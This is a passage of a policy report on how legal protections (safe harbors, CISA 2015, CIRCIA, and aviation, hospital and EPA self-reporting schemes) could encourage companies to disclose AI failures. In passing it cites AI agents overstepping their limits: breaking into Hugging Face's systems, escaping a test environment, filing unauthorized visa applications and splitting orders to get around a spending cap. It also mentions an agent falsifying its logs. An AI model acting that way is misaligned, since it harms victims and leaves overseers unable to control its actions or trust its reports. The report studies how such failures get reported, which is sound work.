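The Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of reports about medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the database's reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found fewer than 1,000, almost all of them about a handful of products.

Most of the other devices may have worked well, but a failing AI device is often hard to spot. If a program that reads scans starts missing tumors because a hospital has bought a new scanner, each missed tumor looks like an ordinary diagnostic error, and someone has to compare many cases to notice the pattern. Babic and colleagues argue that the agency's forms suit traditional devices and have no good way to record this sort of gradual decline.

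The reports that do arrive often contain too little information to be useful. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of them for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 reports (25%), and couldn't tell in another 148 (34%) because the reports lacked detail.

Better reports can show how devices fail. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 266 safety events reported to the FDA involving medical devices that use machine learning. Actual harm occurred in 16% of the events, and another 66% were hazards that could have caused it. The FDA received so many reports of hazards partly because its rule covers dangerous malfunctions as well as injuries. Most events involved problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Mistakes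 in how people used the devices made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely as other events to cause harm. A manufacturer that tested only its algorithm would miss both the data problems and the mistakes in use.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 4 million manufacturer reports. Manufacturers filed about 71% within the required 30 days of learning of the event and about 9% after more than six months. Many of the remaining reports had missing or impossible dates. The study covers every kind of medical device, so the figures for AI products could be better or worse.

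A legal duty to report has produced far more information than the few accounts AI developers have volunteered, but much of it is late or vague. Manufacturers can comply by filling in a form and have little reason to explain a failure well. The best voluntary accounts from 2026 are much more informative. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach describes the attack almost hour by hour in places and identifies the training practices that probably encouraged it.

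### How far companies can be relied on to volunteer

The 2026 cases show that a company will sometimes admit embarrassing failures without legal protection. Anthropic told the police about a false tip that was sitting in a spam folder, and told several organizations about breaches they had missed, while courts were still working out who is liable for an AI agent's actions. Anthropic had already received credit for disclosing three other breaches, and a company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would probably not have gone on to publish the January breach.

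But Hugging Face's post in mid-July set off these disclosures. It prompted OpenAI's inquiry about its own data, and OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review. None of the dated failures in the table from January to June became public before the post. By their own accounts, the developers hadn't yet found most of them, which means nobody had been looking hard enough. Without the post, some of those failures might still be unknown.

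Journalists, members of Congress and attorneys general were all asking questions by autumn, so it is hard to tell whether a developer disclosed a failure willingly or because it expected somebody to find out anyway. Google and Anthropic faced similar legal risks over similar failures but made different choices, so a company's own policies also matter.

The table also covers only companies that build leading models and keep enormous numbers of searchable transcripts. It includes none of the thousands of other businesses that run AI agents, often without the staff or records to notice when one misbehaves. Nobody can count the failures that those businesses missed or that developers kept to themselves. A long list of published failures may even be a sign of a careful company. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called Anthropic's October disclosure encouraging,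 but said it also showed the need for independent verification.

None of the companies had a safe harbor, so the record can't show how many more failures they would report with one. California's November lawsuit may provide better evidence because it uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. If OpenAI publishes fewer failures over the next year while its agents become more capable, fear of liability will be an obvious possible explanation, although better safeguards would produce the same decline.

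## Choosing which legal protection to offer

A government that wants more reports of AI failures can waive the fine, promise not to use the report against the company, keep the report secret, bar its use as evidence in court, or block lawsuits altogether. The right choice depends on what the company fears. If a developer mainly fears being sued, a promise of leniency from the FTC will do little to persuade it to report.

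### What each protection removes and leaves

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waived or reduced penalty | Some or all of one agency's fine | Lawsuits, prosecutors and other agencies | The agency, within its statute |
| Bar on using the report in enforcement | A case built on the report | A case built on other evidence, and lawsuits | An agency for itself; Congress for everyone |
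| Confidentiality and exemption from public-records requests | Access by journalists, competitors and curious plaintiffs | Fines, and discovery of the company's own copy | An agency in part; Congress more firmly |
| Privilege against discovery | The report as evidence in a lawsuit | Logs, messages and testimony, and often fines | Usually Congress |
| Immunity from private suits | Damages | Fines and prosecution | Congress, or a state for claims under its own law |

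The last column matters because an agency can act in weeks, whereas Congress may take years. But an agency can offer only protections within its own authority. For example, if the FTC waives its own penalty, California's attorney general can still sue.

Barring the agency from using a company's report against it gives the company less reason to report than waiving the fine does. In the earlier worked example, a developer faced a $10 million fine, $40 million in damages and a 30% chance of discovery, so silence cost it $15 million on average. Suppose the developer reports confidentially and the agency can't use the report, but can still fine the developer if it learns of the failure some other way. The expected cost is still $15 million, made up of $3 million in fines and $12 million in damages. The bar keeps the report from increasing the developer's liability, but the developer saves nothing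 by filing and still has to pay its lawyers to write the report. A waiver would save it the $3 million expected fine.

Immunity from private suits is a much stronger incentive to report. A developer with immunity would save $5 million by reporting even if the agency imposed the full $10 million fine, but the businesses whose systems the developer's agent damaged would get nothing.

### Protecting the report and protecting the facts

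Suppose the company with the buying agent reports its failure under a law that bars the unpaid supplier's lawyer from reading the report or showing it to a jury. The lawyer can still demand the message in which an engineer pointed out the flaw in March, question that engineer under oath, and hire an expert to examine the software. The supplier may well prove everything in the report without seeing it.

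The supplier is still worse off without access to a candid report, from which its lawyer could have learned which engineer to question and which month's messages to request. Finding that out through discovery costs money, and may cost more than a $40,000 claim is worth.

Lawmakers have a good reason to protect only the report, not the facts in it. If reporting a fact made it secret, a company could hide its worst evidence by sending it to the government. Attorney-client privilege likewise protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts.

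Documents that fall between the two are harder to classify. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, classifies them by purpose. Its protections, in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, keep out of court the report and any record a company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it, but leave everything else open to discovery.

An engineer's analysis of why the agent split its orders would probably fail that test, because the company also needs the analysis to fix the software. Capital One lost protection for its breach report for a similar reason. A developer that follows the October practices will usually have an unprotected root-cause analysis that contains most of what the protected report does. A privilege for the report is most useful when the report contains something the company wouldn't otherwise have written down, such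 as a frank comparison with earlier failures.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The main federal law protecting companies that share information about computer security threats is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is usually called CISA 2015, which makes it easy to confuse with CISA, the agency. Sen. Gary Peters, who wants to renew the act, has accused its chief opponent, Sen. Rand Paul, of conflating the two, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

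The act covers two kinds of technical information. A *cyber threat indicator* is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A *defensive measure* is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks a malicious address. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share either kind with the government or another company for a cybersecurity purpose, even if other laws would forbid it. The company must first remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing this information between competitors is also exempt from antitrust law, which otherwise makes lawyers wary of such exchanges.

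The *liability protection* is narrow. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss any suit against a company "for the sharing or receipt" of an indicator. For example, a customer can't sue a company for sharing the customer's network data in a warning, but can still sue over the breach that prompted the warning. The act also creates no duty to share.

A company that shares an indicator with the government generally gets this protection only if it uses a process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. It can send the indicator by email, through a web form or automatically from its own systems. It is also protected outside this process when it follows up on an indicator it has already shared or, if it is regulated, when it talks to its own federal regulator about a threat. The statute lets the president open a second channel at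 another agency, but not at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

This is awkward for AI developers because the October guidance offers them channels to NIST and the NSA as well as CISA, and a developer that reported only to NIST or the NSA would probably not get the liability protection. Homeland Security also passes the indicators it receives to several other agencies, including the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which Clayton runs.

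The act also gives shared indicators protections that the U.S. Code doesn't tie to that channel. Federal and state agencies must withhold them from public-records requests. Sharing an indicator also doesn't waive privilege, a protection that the appeals court in the Superman case refused to give documents in general. But the act doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in discovery.

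Regulators may not use an indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including by bringing an enforcement action, but they may use it to help write new cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" makes the protection weaker than it looks, since an agency that brings a case usually believes that the company broke the law. The risk is small for a bank that reports how criminals got into its network, but greater for a developer whose own agent broke into someone else's network.

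Prosecutors have more freedom than regulators and can use shared indicators to investigate and prosecute several kinds of crime, including offenses under the main federal hacking statute. An AI company that shares the method its agent used to enter someone else's server may be giving prosecutors information about a possible hacking offense. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a person had the necessary intent.

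### Lapses, extensions and falling use

The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, in government funding bills. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) counts two lapses, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful". The most recent extension became law on September 2, 2026, and runs until December 11, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026).

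As of December 9, Congress had not finished extending the act again. That day the House voted 344 to 74 to fund most of the government through March 19 (Santaliz, 2026, *House passes bill to avert government shutdown*). Matishak had reported that the bill included an extension of the act. But the Senate was working on its own larger package, which included a farm bill and more money for weapons (Freking, 2026, *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*). The act will lapse again unless the two chambers agree on a bill by midnight on December 11.

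Few people in Washington object to what the act does. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and Peters has a bipartisan bill to extend the act through fiscal 2035. Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants to attach a ban on officials pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats take over the Senate in January. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters' bill, to lead the committee, so a longer renewal may have a better chance in 2027.

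Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but information they share during one may not be. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a coalition of 35 industry groups urged Congress in November to extend the protections. These groups have an interest in keeping their immunity, and the effect so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organizations from starting to share, a group that would include an AI developer setting up its first reporting program.

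Legal protection also hasn't been enough to keep up sharing through the government's own system. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped sharing over security concerns. The liability protection was in force throughout. Companies evidently also care whether the system is secure and whether they get anything useful back.

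### The stronger protections in CIRCIA

CIRCIA protects whole reports and not only technical indicators, and it offers more protection in court.

| | 2015 act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Threat indicators and defensive measures | Reports of cyber incidents and ransom payments |
| Use by regulators | Barred against lawful activities | Barred if the government learned of the incident only from the report, with one exception |
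| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Privilege | Survives | Survives |
| Discovery and evidence | No bar | Bars the report and records made only to prepare it |
| Private lawsuits | No suit over the sharing | No suit over the submission |
| Criminal investigations | Allowed for listed crimes | Allowed for crimes arising from the incident |

The exception for regulators applies when an agency lets companies satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. Companies have long asked for a single report that would satisfy every agency, but under CIRCIA they can lose their protection from any agency that accepts the CISA filing in place of a separate report.

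The protection against regulators also depends on the report being the government's only source. If Hugging Face had told a regulator about an attack that OpenAI had reported to CISA, the regulator could have acted on what Hugging Face said. This is fair to victims, because the attacker's report doesn't stop a regulator from acting on theirs. It also means the protection is strongest for failures nobody else has noticed.

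Prosecutors can use a CIRCIA report to investigate a crime, but the law keeps the report itself out of evidence. They would have to prove their case with the logs and witnesses the report led them to.

The U.S. Code applies these protections to voluntary reports "in the same manner and to the same extent" as to required ones, so an AI developer wouldn't have to belong to a critical sector to benefit. But the liability protection covers only reports that conform to CISA's rule, which CISA hasn't finalized, so a cautious company would hesitate to rely on that protection yet.

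CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The agency sent a final draft to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the draft was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The text isn't public. The White House budget office often clears such drafts within a few weeks. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a post from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the main points companies may still want to argue about, including who has to report and what counts as an incident.

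In the meantime, Mascellino notes, a company that reports to CISA voluntarily can ask for protection under an older program for critical infrastructure information. The program, which Congress created in 2002, exempts submissions from public-records requests and limits their use in civil lawsuits, but the company has to mark them with a statement specified in the U.S. Code. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, and it isn't clear that a developer's test environment would qualify.

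### When there is no attacker

Congress wrote these laws with criminals and foreign spies in mind. An AI agent that oversteps its task may have no attacker behind it, so whether the laws cover it depends on their definitions.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describe a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system that may result in "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security of a system or its information. This definition doesn't require a human attacker or a hostile motive, though a lawyer could argue that software doesn't make an "effort". An "incident" is easier to show because it requires only an occurrence that endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority".

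Both definitions are about harm to computers and the information on them, though, and many AI failures do a different kind of harm. The buying agent that splits its orders damages the company's bank balance. The spending cap it gets around probably isn't a "security control" either, because the law reserves that term for safeguards on systems and information. Here is how the two laws would probably apply to several failures described earlier:

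| Failure | 2015 act | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Covers the method they used | Covers a report by Hugging Face; a report by OpenAI is a less natural fit |
| A test agent reaches the internet through a badly configured server and downloads a manual | Covers the flaw in the server | Probably doesn't apply, since nothing was endangered |
| An agent falsifies its logs | Probably covers the method | May apply, because the agent corrupted information |
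| An agent files unauthorized visa applications through a public form | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The buying agent gets around its spending cap | Probably doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply |

CIRCIA doesn't cover near-misses, which are events that threatened a system but didn't compromise it. The 2015 act does cover a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, so a company with a computer security near-miss can use only the weaker of the two laws.

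Even when the 2015 act applies, it may not cover what a company is most afraid to disclose. An indicator is the information *necessary* to describe a threat. An account of how an agent got through a gateway fits that description, but the fact that an engineer warned about the gateway in March and the company put off the repair probably doesn't. Another developer could use the protected information to fix its own gateway, but it wouldn't learn why the company left a known problem alone for three months.

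Cyberattack reports also usually come from the victim, and CIRCIA even requires CISA to conceal the identity of "the victim who reported the information" when it shares lessons with the public. A developer that reports that its agent attacked someone else, however, may be at fault. Protecting a possible wrongdoer from its regulator is harder to justify than protecting a victim, and neither law was written to provide that justification.

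Daniel told Roll Call that there is a good argument that the 2015 definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them. He gave the example of *distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities. Adding these would be sensible, but it would not cover the buying agent, a case with no attacker. To cover that case, Congress would have to protect reports about what an AI system did without instructions, whether or not it endangered a computer. The October definition of a control incident would be a good starting point.

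### Victims and the case against immunity

The obvious objection to immunity from private suits is that victims bear their losses so that the government can get information. The supplier would go unpaid for its goods so that other companies could learn about spending caps, an arrangement it never agreed to. Immunity also weakens deterrence.

Supporters of legal protection can reply that it needn't go that far. CIRCIA's immunity applies only to lawsuits based solely on the submission of a report. The supplier could still sue for its money, using the company's logs and engineers' testimony. It would lose only the use of the report, which might not exist without the protection, so on this view it is no worse off than if the company had kept quiet.

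That reply is only half convincing, because a right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know whom to sue. The businesses in the worked example would keep their claims but usually wouldn't bring them.

The government could require a developer to notify victims as a condition of protection. That would solve the victims' problem, but it would hurt the developer as much as a public report would, so the developer would stay silent.

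One compromise would be to let victims recover their actual losses but spare a company that reports and notifies them from punitive damages. Suppose half of the developer's $40 million in damages is punitive, the same share as in the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. Reporting would then cost $20 million, and it would be cheaper on average than staying silent if the chance of discovery was above 40%, rather than 80% with full damages. The businesses could still recover all their losses, and they would know whom to claim them from. An agency couldn't offer this by itself, since most of these claims arise under state law. Congress or the states would have to pass a law, and the 2015 act's record suggests that this is unlikely to happen soon.

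## What self-reporting schemes in aviation, medicine and environmental law achieved

For decades, pilots, airlines, hospitals and factories have reported their own failures in return for legal protection. Auditors and economists have studied the results, so the evidence on these schemes is much better than the evidence on anything yet tried for AI.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Main protection |
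|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots and other individuals | NASA, the space agency | 10 days | No fine or license suspension |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Airlines and other aviation companies | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Usually 24 hours | No fine |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | Hospitals and other healthcare providers | Independent safety organizations | None | Privilege against use in lawsuits |
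| Audit Policy | Companies that environmental law covers | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 21 days | A smaller fine |

### Pilots reporting to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the crash investigation, which revealed how little safety information people in aviation shared.

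The FAA, which licenses pilots, started its aviation safety reporting program in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more if another agency, NASA, read the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA protects the people who report. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, can describe a hazard or a mistake. The reporter's name goes on a separate strip of the form, which NASA time-stamps and returns without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes any other details that could identify the people involved.

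The FAA can't use the report in an enforcement case. If it learns of the mistake some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
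- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection. NASA passes them, with the reporter's name, to the FAA and to accident investigators or the Justice Department.

A pilot has little to lose by filing a report. Filing doesn't make the FAA more likely to discover the mistake, and if the FAA does discover it, the stamped strip removes the penalty. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get this waiver. Pilots also have less reason than AI developers to worry about leaks because, according to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

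NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, although FAA's *Business Rules* note that fewer than 20% go into its database. The volume suggests that people trust the system, but it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but engines, navigation and training have also improved. The reports can't show how common a problem is either, because people choose whether to file. A rise in reports about one runway could mean the runway has become more dangerous or more pilots have heard about the penalty waiver.

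Auditors have criticized two related programs for aviation workers. One lets airline employees report safety violations to their employer and the FAA without fear of punishment. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* describes a 2009 audit that called this program "a missed opportunity" and urged the FAA to make clear to employees that the program isn't an amnesty. According to Safety+Health's *OIG: FAA needs to improve incident reporting system oversight*, auditors found that the other program, for air traffic controllers, made it harder for the FAA to discipline or remove unsafe workers involved in serious crashes if they had reported their own involvement. NASA's system avoids that problem by excluding accidents.

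### Airlines reporting to the FAA

An AI developer deciding whether to tell a regulator about a failure is in a position more like an airline's than a pilot's. Under FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009), an airline reports its own violation to the FAA inspector who oversees it, ordinarily within 24 hours of discovering it, and follows up with a written report within 10 working days. The FAA then sends a letter of correction instead of seeking a fine, provided that:

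- the airline reported the violation immediately, before the FAA learned of it by other means;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it doesn't cast doubt on whether the airline is qualified to operate;
- the airline stopped the violation at once; and
- the airline has a plan and a schedule for preventing a repeat, including a later self-audit to check that the plan worked.

The FAA ordinarily won't waive the fine if an airline reports a violation during an inspection, because the airline expects one, or in connection with an accident or incident. Under a similar rule, OpenAI probably couldn't have gotten a waiver for the Hugging Face breach. The FAA decides case by case whether to forgive a repeated violation. It keeps the airline's records from the public, but the program doesn't protect the airline from lawsuits.

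In the best-known abuse of the program, Southwest Airlines told the FAA in 2007 that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 planes, and then kept flying them. It later paid $7.5 million to settle the case. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had let the airline repeatedly disclose violations of safety directives without making sure the airline had a way to prevent them.

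The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) examined whether the program had improved since then. 98% of the country's main passenger and cargo airlines had taken part since 2008. The auditors visited ten of them and reviewed a random sample of 110 of the 1,335 disclosures those airlines had made in under five years.

In 77 of the 110 cases, FAA inspectors recorded no details of any check on the airline's repair. In 42, the file had too little information to show that the repair was in place and working. Three of the ten airlines had never done the self-audits that the program required.

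The FAA also had trouble noticing when an airline kept reporting the same problem. Inspectors at eight of the ten offices relied on experience and memory to spot repeats, even though many offices had high staff turnover. One new inspector accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realizing that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones from that airline. Another airline missed a mandatory battery inspection and promised to upgrade the software that alerted its mechanics. It had trouble with the upgrade, missed a second inspection and disclosed that too, but its FAA inspectors still didn't know that it had never made the promised upgrade.

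Part of the trouble was that the FAA's electronic form had no section for the root cause, and none of the 53 inspectors the auditors interviewed helped to identify it. Finding the cause could prevent repeat errors. After one airline flew a plane four times with an expired battery, it traced the error to its system for tracking parts, corrected the system and had no more such incidents to report.

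The FAA didn't analyze the disclosures for industry-wide risks, although a few local offices used them to plan inspections. The DOT Office of Inspector General found similar weaknesses in a separate FAA program for disclosing hazardous cargo violations. That program lacked adequate controls to ensure that airlines fixed their problems.

The waiver of fines persuaded nearly every airline to report, but the FAA often didn't learn much from the reports or check what airlines did next. An AI agency could easily have the same problem. If it had hundreds of disclosures and only a few people to read them, a developer could report the same kind of escape every few months and promise a new fix each time.

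### Hospitals reporting to safety organizations

In medicine, Congress protected the report instead of waiving a penalty. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send accounts and analysis of its errors to a patient safety organization, which studies errors at its member hospitals and advises on preventing more. These organizations can be private or public, but they can't be regulators or health insurers. The federal government certifies them but doesn't fund their work.

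The privilege applies if the hospital prepared the material for a safety organization and sent it there. An injured patient's lawyer then generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and the public can't get it through a records request. The act doesn't protect original records, such as the patient's chart, or excuse the hospital from filing reports that other laws require. The patient can still sue using the chart and the testimony of doctors and nurses.

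State courts have disagreed about how far the privilege reaches, mostly because hospitals keep incident reports for several reasons at once. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a study by the watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services, describes the main disputes:

- In 2012 an Illinois appeals court protected a pharmacy's incident reports.
- In 2014 Kentucky's supreme court held that the act doesn't protect reports that a hospital creates to comply with state law.
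- In 2016 the same court said that the privilege does cover documents that a hospital creates solely for a safety organization.
- In 2017 Florida's supreme court reached a conclusion similar to Kentucky's 2014 ruling. Florida's voters had amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of medical errors.

The US Supreme Court declined to review the 2014 and 2017 rulings. Federal guidance in 2016 also denied the privilege to any information that a hospital prepares for another purpose. If an AI developer under a similar law wrote one account of a failure for both California's Office of Emergency Services and a safety organization, a court might well decide that the account wasn't privileged.

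The 2019 study, based on 474 responses from a random sample of hospitals, estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a safety organization. Of those, 83% said the legal protections were a very important reason to join, and 80% said the organization's advice had helped prevent further errors. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and a hospital that pays for a service may be inclined to think it works.

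Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that stayed out of the program said uncertainty about the protections was a factor, and 97% said the program duplicated other safety work. A clearer privilege would probably have brought in some of these hospitals, but many had decided that another reporting program wasn't worth the effort.

Some hospitals were more willing to talk about errors than to report them in writing. Several safety organizations hold confidential meetings called *safe tables*, where staff from different hospitals discuss errors and possible solutions. One organization told the auditors that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding these meetings, although its members were still hesitant to submit written reports.

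The act also called for a national network of databases to combine reports, but the network has been much less successful. The government didn't launch the network's public website until 2019. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only three of 44 patient safety organizations that worked with hospitals sent data to the network in 2022. The network received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single safety organization told the auditors that it collects 500,000 a year.

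One cause was distrust. Some hospitals feared that the department would punish them for what they shared, even though the network receives data only after a contractor has removed identifying details. Another was that the organizations defined and recorded errors differently. The department's standard forms didn't suit many events, and one organization said in the 2019 study that as many as 80% of its reports ended up in the category "other".

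The 2025 report concludes that the program "has fallen short" nationally, even though it helped some hospitals. The watchdog had found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients were harmed by their care in 2008 and 25% in 2018. These figures can't show what the rate would have been without the program, but they make a large national improvement unlikely.

Hospitals also failed to notice many of the errors that the act was supposed to help them report. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' internal systems had missed about half of the events that the office's medical reviewers identified, often because staff didn't consider them harm. The hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. AI developers have similarly overlooked misbehavior by agents that was in their logs for months.

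A legal duty to report doesn't seem to have made hospitals report reliably either, though the evidence comes from a small sample. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) identified 15 recorded events that federal programs or state law required hospitals to report. Hospitals had reported only five of them, and two of the unreported events had contributed to patients' deaths.

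Patients have little role in the program. Members of one patient safety group told the auditors that hospitals may be sending reports to safety organizations just to keep the reports from patients and their families. The auditors didn't establish whether this happens, but it would be an obvious way to misuse the privilege.

### Companies reporting to the EPA

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors studied its own air pollution, found far more than regulators knew about, and told the state of Colorado, which fined it. Other companies took this as a warning not to look too closely at their own emissions. By 2001 about half the states had given companies a privilege for environmental audits, immunity for violations they disclosed, or both. The EPA opposed these laws and in 1995 adopted its own Audit Policy, which reduces fines without making anything secret.

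The EPA sets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance.
2. It didn't find the violation through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway, including through a tip.
5. It corrected the violation, usually within 60 days.
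6. It took steps to prevent a repeat.
7. The facility hadn't had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation wasn't part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation didn't cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated with the EPA.

An EPA fine usually has two parts. The *gravity* part punishes the company according to how serious the violation was, and the *economic benefit* part takes back what it gained by breaking the law, such as the money it saved by not installing a filter. A company that meets all nine conditions pays none of the gravity part. If it meets all but the first, it pays a quarter of that part. The EPA can still collect the economic benefit in both cases. The EPA won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company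 that meets the relevant conditions, but the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits.

Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures to the EPA between 1995 and 2020. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, quotes the agency as saying that serious harm or imminent danger led it to refuse a penalty reduction fewer than a dozen times. This is probably because companies with serious violations rarely came forward, though the EPA may instead have been generous.

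Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, tested this using EPA records from 1994 to 1999. They compared 137 Audit Policy cases, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA had brought in the ordinary way.

| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that concerned reporting or record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for disclosure | $5,674 | $17,800 in cases the EPA decided itself; $527,236 in court cases |

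The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 600 violations, most of them failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Even when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, so that a few huge cases like this couldn't distort the results, over 70% of the Audit Policy cases concerned reporting. A paperwork violation can matter, since firefighters need to know where a company stores acid. But companies rarely used the policy to disclose actual pollution.

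Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the fine may explain this. A company that reports avoids the gravity part of the fine but still pays the economic benefit part, while one that stays silent risks the whole fine. If the chance of detection is *p*, reporting saves money on average when the gravity part is a larger share of the fine than 1 − *p*. At a 30% chance of detection, the gravity part must be more than 70% of the fine.

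GTE had saved only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, and the gravity part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. By this formula, reporting was worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 2%. For a factory that had saved a large sum by not treating its waste, the chance of detection would have to be much higher for reporting to be worthwhile.

An AI regulator that copied the EPA's rule would have the same difficulty with a developer that skipped safety tests to release a model sooner. Taking back the profit from the early release would discourage the developer from disclosing the skipped tests, but letting the developer keep it would reward skipping them.

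Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data couldn't test. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find than leaks. Disclosing illegal pollution is more likely to help someone sue. Some companies may also disclose minor violations to draw attention away from major ones.

### Whether inspections prompt disclosure and disclosers improve

*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarizes evidence that companies were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when regulators had singled them out for scrutiny. This fits the theory that a higher chance of detection makes reporting more attractive.

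*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no such effect. It compared all 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 non-users that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. This comparison could hide the effect of inspections, because the non-users had all attracted regulators' attention too. A comparison with companies that regulators had left alone would be a better test. The study also found, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had, that companies mainly disclosed reporting violations, and that large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones.

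In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied companies that had disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. On average, these companies then complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from them, and Toffel and Short concluded that the improvement justified this shift.

However, the average combines facilities with different results. A 2008 version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, which measured abnormal releases of toxic pollution, found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean records. If regulators scrutinize a company less whenever it discloses a violation, a careless company has a reason to disclose something minor, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected.

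The results also don't prove that disclosing made anyone safer, because a company that had already decided to take pollution more seriously might both disclose its violations and reduce its emissions. Continued oversight seems to matter, though. Short says in *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, that companies that promise to police themselves comply better under certain conditions, and that watching them works better than warning them.

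An AI agency would find it harder than the EPA does to decide which companies to trust. The EPA can look up a factory's past inspections. Leading AI developers have no comparable record, so for now an agency has little basis for inspecting a developer less just because it reports its failures.

### What could carry over to AI

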